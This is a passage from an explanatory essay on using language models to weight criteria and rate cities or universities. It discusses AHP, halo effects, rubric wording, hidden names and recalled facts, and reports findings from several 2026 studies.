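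People often find it hard to give each criterion a percentage weight. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) replaces this with simpler questions. People compare two criteria at a time, judging which matters more and by how much on a scale from 1 to 9, and AHP derives the weights from all their answers. It also checks whether the answers are consistent. If jobs matter three times as much as housing cost, and housing cost three times as much as safety, then jobs should matter nine times as much as safety. Answering 5 for jobs against safety gives an inconsistency ratio of 0.03, which passes the usual limit of 0.1, while answering 2 gives 0.22 and fails.

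A model can answer these questions for the user, but its answers may depend on which criterion comes first. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which covers rubrics for judging model replies, therefore asks about each pair in both orders and counts the two criteria as equal if the answers conflict. *CritLens* (2026) recommends that users treat model-generated criteria and weights as a starting point to correct.

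Having several simulated people negotiate the weights seems less useful. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, gave models the roles of different clinic staff and asked how much patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime mattered. The roles gave different answers at first, but discussion could erase or even reverse those differences, whereas averaging the numbers kept them. In a second experiment, the models chose between ways of running an emergency department, and their choices depended largely on which option came first. The options' waiting times and opening hours helped predict new choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. If a simulated student, parent and employer agreed on weights for ranking universities, their agreement might therefore not mean much.

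*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) is the most direct test of AHP on universities. The researchers gave two models the top ten universities from the QS and US News global rankings and asked for a new order, either directly or through AHP. The table shows how well each new order matched the published one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

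| | QS, direct | QS, with AHP | US News, direct | US News, with AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Ten universities make 45 pairs, and each of the two QS differences comes from a single pair changing order. On US News, AHP corrected five pairs for Qwen but put two correct pairs in the wrong order for GPT-4o-mini. That is too little evidence to say that the method helps. The models also chose the criteria and weights and calculated the totals themselves, and they could see the universities' names while doing so.

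The ranking should be judged by whether its order follows from the applicant's weights, and calculating the totals outside the model ensures that it does. It doesn't need to match QS. QS doesn't count cost, so a ranking that reflects the priorities of an applicant with little money ought to differ from it.

### One criterion and one option at a time

Changing the weights does not remove a halo effect. If a good general impression of Merrow adds a point to each of its ratings, its total rises by one point, because the weights add up to 100%. The risk is greater when the model gives all its ratings in one reply. Feuer and colleagues collected theirs that way, and the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93, so rating five criteria was little better than rating one.

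The best evidence for scoring each criterion separately comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five skills. Good writers tend to do well on several skills, so Sunkavalli measured the halo effect as the correlation between a judge's ratings that remained after allowing for the quality of the essay. When six of the cheaper models rated each skill in a separate request, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. People show the effect too, and on two sets of English essays, no model showed more of it than the more affected of two trained human raters.

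Advantages also go together in real cities, so a high correlation between the ratings for jobs and safety doesn't prove a halo effect. A researcher can compare that correlation with the one between employment and crime statistics for the same cities. If the ratings correlate at 0.8 and the statistics at 0.3, a general impression of each city probably accounts for much of the gap.

Rating each criterion in a separate request doesn't guarantee correct ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges on chatbot replies, essays and chemistry answers, and ran three language models both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. Wherever the criteria had graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. When a classifier called Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong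 answer 96% of the time, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent. Averaging ratings from three models would therefore remove some noise but not a bias they share.

It is less clear whether to show the model one option per prompt or several. Seeing several lets the model compare them directly, which helps it apply one standard, but their order may affect the ratings, and a very safe city could make an ordinary one look dangerous. Showing one option per prompt avoids both problems, but without a comparison, the model needs a concrete description of each level of the scale to stay consistent. A compromise is to include the same two reference cities, with their ratings, in every prompt.

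The same model version should rate every option. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark for the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000. If a user rated Merrow before such an update and Osterby after it, the difference between their scores would be meaningless.

### How much detail a criterion needs

"Safety: rate from 1 to 10" could refer to street crime, traffic deaths or earthquakes. A longer definition may not improve the scoring, since the results for essays are mixed. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Each model marked every essay under 27 prompts, which combined three levels of detail in the criteria (none, a summary of the grade bands, or the full marking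 rubric) with three amounts of guidance about the usual spread of marks and three ways of arriving at a mark.

The detail of the criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in Gemini's average error from one prompt to another, with an uncertainty range of 29% to 78%. Among single essays, the criteria explained only about 1.5% of the variation in Gemini's marks. The detail of the criteria had no significant effect on the error of GPT-5.4 or Claude. For those two, the method of arriving at a mark mattered most, and guidance about the usual marks also affected Claude.

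A more detailed rubric didn't always make the marks more accurate. At one university, the most accurate combination of model and prompt was Gemini with the full rubric, with a typical error of 5.8 marks out of 100. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0. At another university, Gemini with the full rubric was the worst combination, with an error of 13.9, compared with 11.4 for the average mark. At the third, the best result came from Gemini with no rubric. These are the extremes of many combinations tried on about 50 essays per university, so some of the contrast is luck. The results are still a reason to test a definition on a few familiar cities before relying on it.

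A city rubric might include, as examples, two or three cities that the user has already rated. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric brought models' scores closer to those of human raters, though the effect depended on the model and the subject. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using any human ratings made the model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

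The numbers on the scale can affect the ratings too. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales while keeping the description of each level, and found that the change affected every judge to some degree. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and changing the rating scale shifted their measured bias by up to 0.93 points. Using one scale for all the cities makes such a shift more likely to affect them all alike, but whether a city meets a fixed threshold such as "at least 7 for safety" can still depend on the scale.

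### Hidden names

Removing the name from a city's or university's profile should remove the influence of its fame, as long as the remaining facts don't identify it. But it also keeps the model from using what it knows about the place beyond the profile. *UniRank* (Riyazimehr and Mahmoudi, 2026) shows how much this loss of knowledge can matter. GPT-5.2 estimated where universities stood in the Times Higher Education ranking without seeing their names, countries or paper titles. The model received 16 measures of research, such as numbers of publications and citations, along with the ranking's official weights. It made an initial estimate, looked up named universities with similar ranks, compared their figures with those of the hidden university, and adjusted its answer. The data it could search excluded the hidden university.

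Across 352 universities, the estimated ranks correlated with the real ones at 0.77. The overall order matched fairly well, but individual estimates were often far off. In a ranking of about 2,100 universities, half of the estimates missed by more than 130 places. Only 40% came within 100 places, though the estimates for 19 of the 21 universities in the top group did. The model gave a range of about 43 places on average, and the true rank fell inside it just 8% of the time. Looking up similar universities did not significantly change the average error.

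The estimates were too low by 190 places on average. Yale, officially 10th, was estimated at about 310th, and Oxford, officially first, at 95th. Riyazimehr and Mahmoudi attribute most of the worst errors to missing information about reputation and teaching, which count for much of the official score but aren't among the 16 measures. Faulty data caused other errors. Michigan fell from 23rd to about 1,005th, partly because the database contained implausibly low figures for it, and the data for Toulouse covered only one of its institutions.

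The researchers also report a "Memorization Index" of zero as evidence that the model wasn't recalling ranks. The index counts only exact predictions of a single rank, but the prompt required a range, so zero was almost guaranteed. The large errors for Yale and Oxford are more convincing evidence. The study doesn't include a run with the names shown or a comparison with an ordinary statistical formula using the same 16 measures, so it can't show what the names would have added or how much the model contributed.

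A user can run the missing comparison on a small scale by rating the same profiles with and without names. Suppose hiding Merrow's name lowers its ratings for jobs, safety and diversity by one point each, while housing cost, calculated from rent, stays at 3. The total then drops from 6.45 to 5.75. The quoted evidence helps explain the drop. If the model cited a large employer for the named city that the profile doesn't mention, the user can check that fact, add it to the profile and run both versions again. A drop that remains once the profile contains every relevant fact is probably due to the name.

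### Supplied facts and recalled facts

Ratings are easier to check when the model is given the facts to use. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the profile, although a real quotation may still have had little influence on the rating. The model should also be able to answer "not enough evidence", since a blank cell is more useful than a guess. Compiling the profiles takes work, and any errors in them, like those for Michigan, carry over into the ranking.

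Local-language bias is easier to locate in separate ratings than in an overall score. Suppose the model receives the same crime figures in both languages but rates Merrow's safety as 6 in English and 8 in the city's own language. The total rises by half a point, and the table shows that the safety rating caused the increase. The user can then average the two ratings or replace them with one calculated from the crime figures.

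Recalled facts go out of date, and the rating doesn't show it. If a model gives Merrow's rent as £1,500, a figure from a few years ago, and the user puts that number into the formula, the housing rating rises from 3 to 5 and the total becomes 7.05, equal to Osterby's. Asking the model to list each figure and its year before rating the city would expose the mistake, as would rating the city again with current figures.
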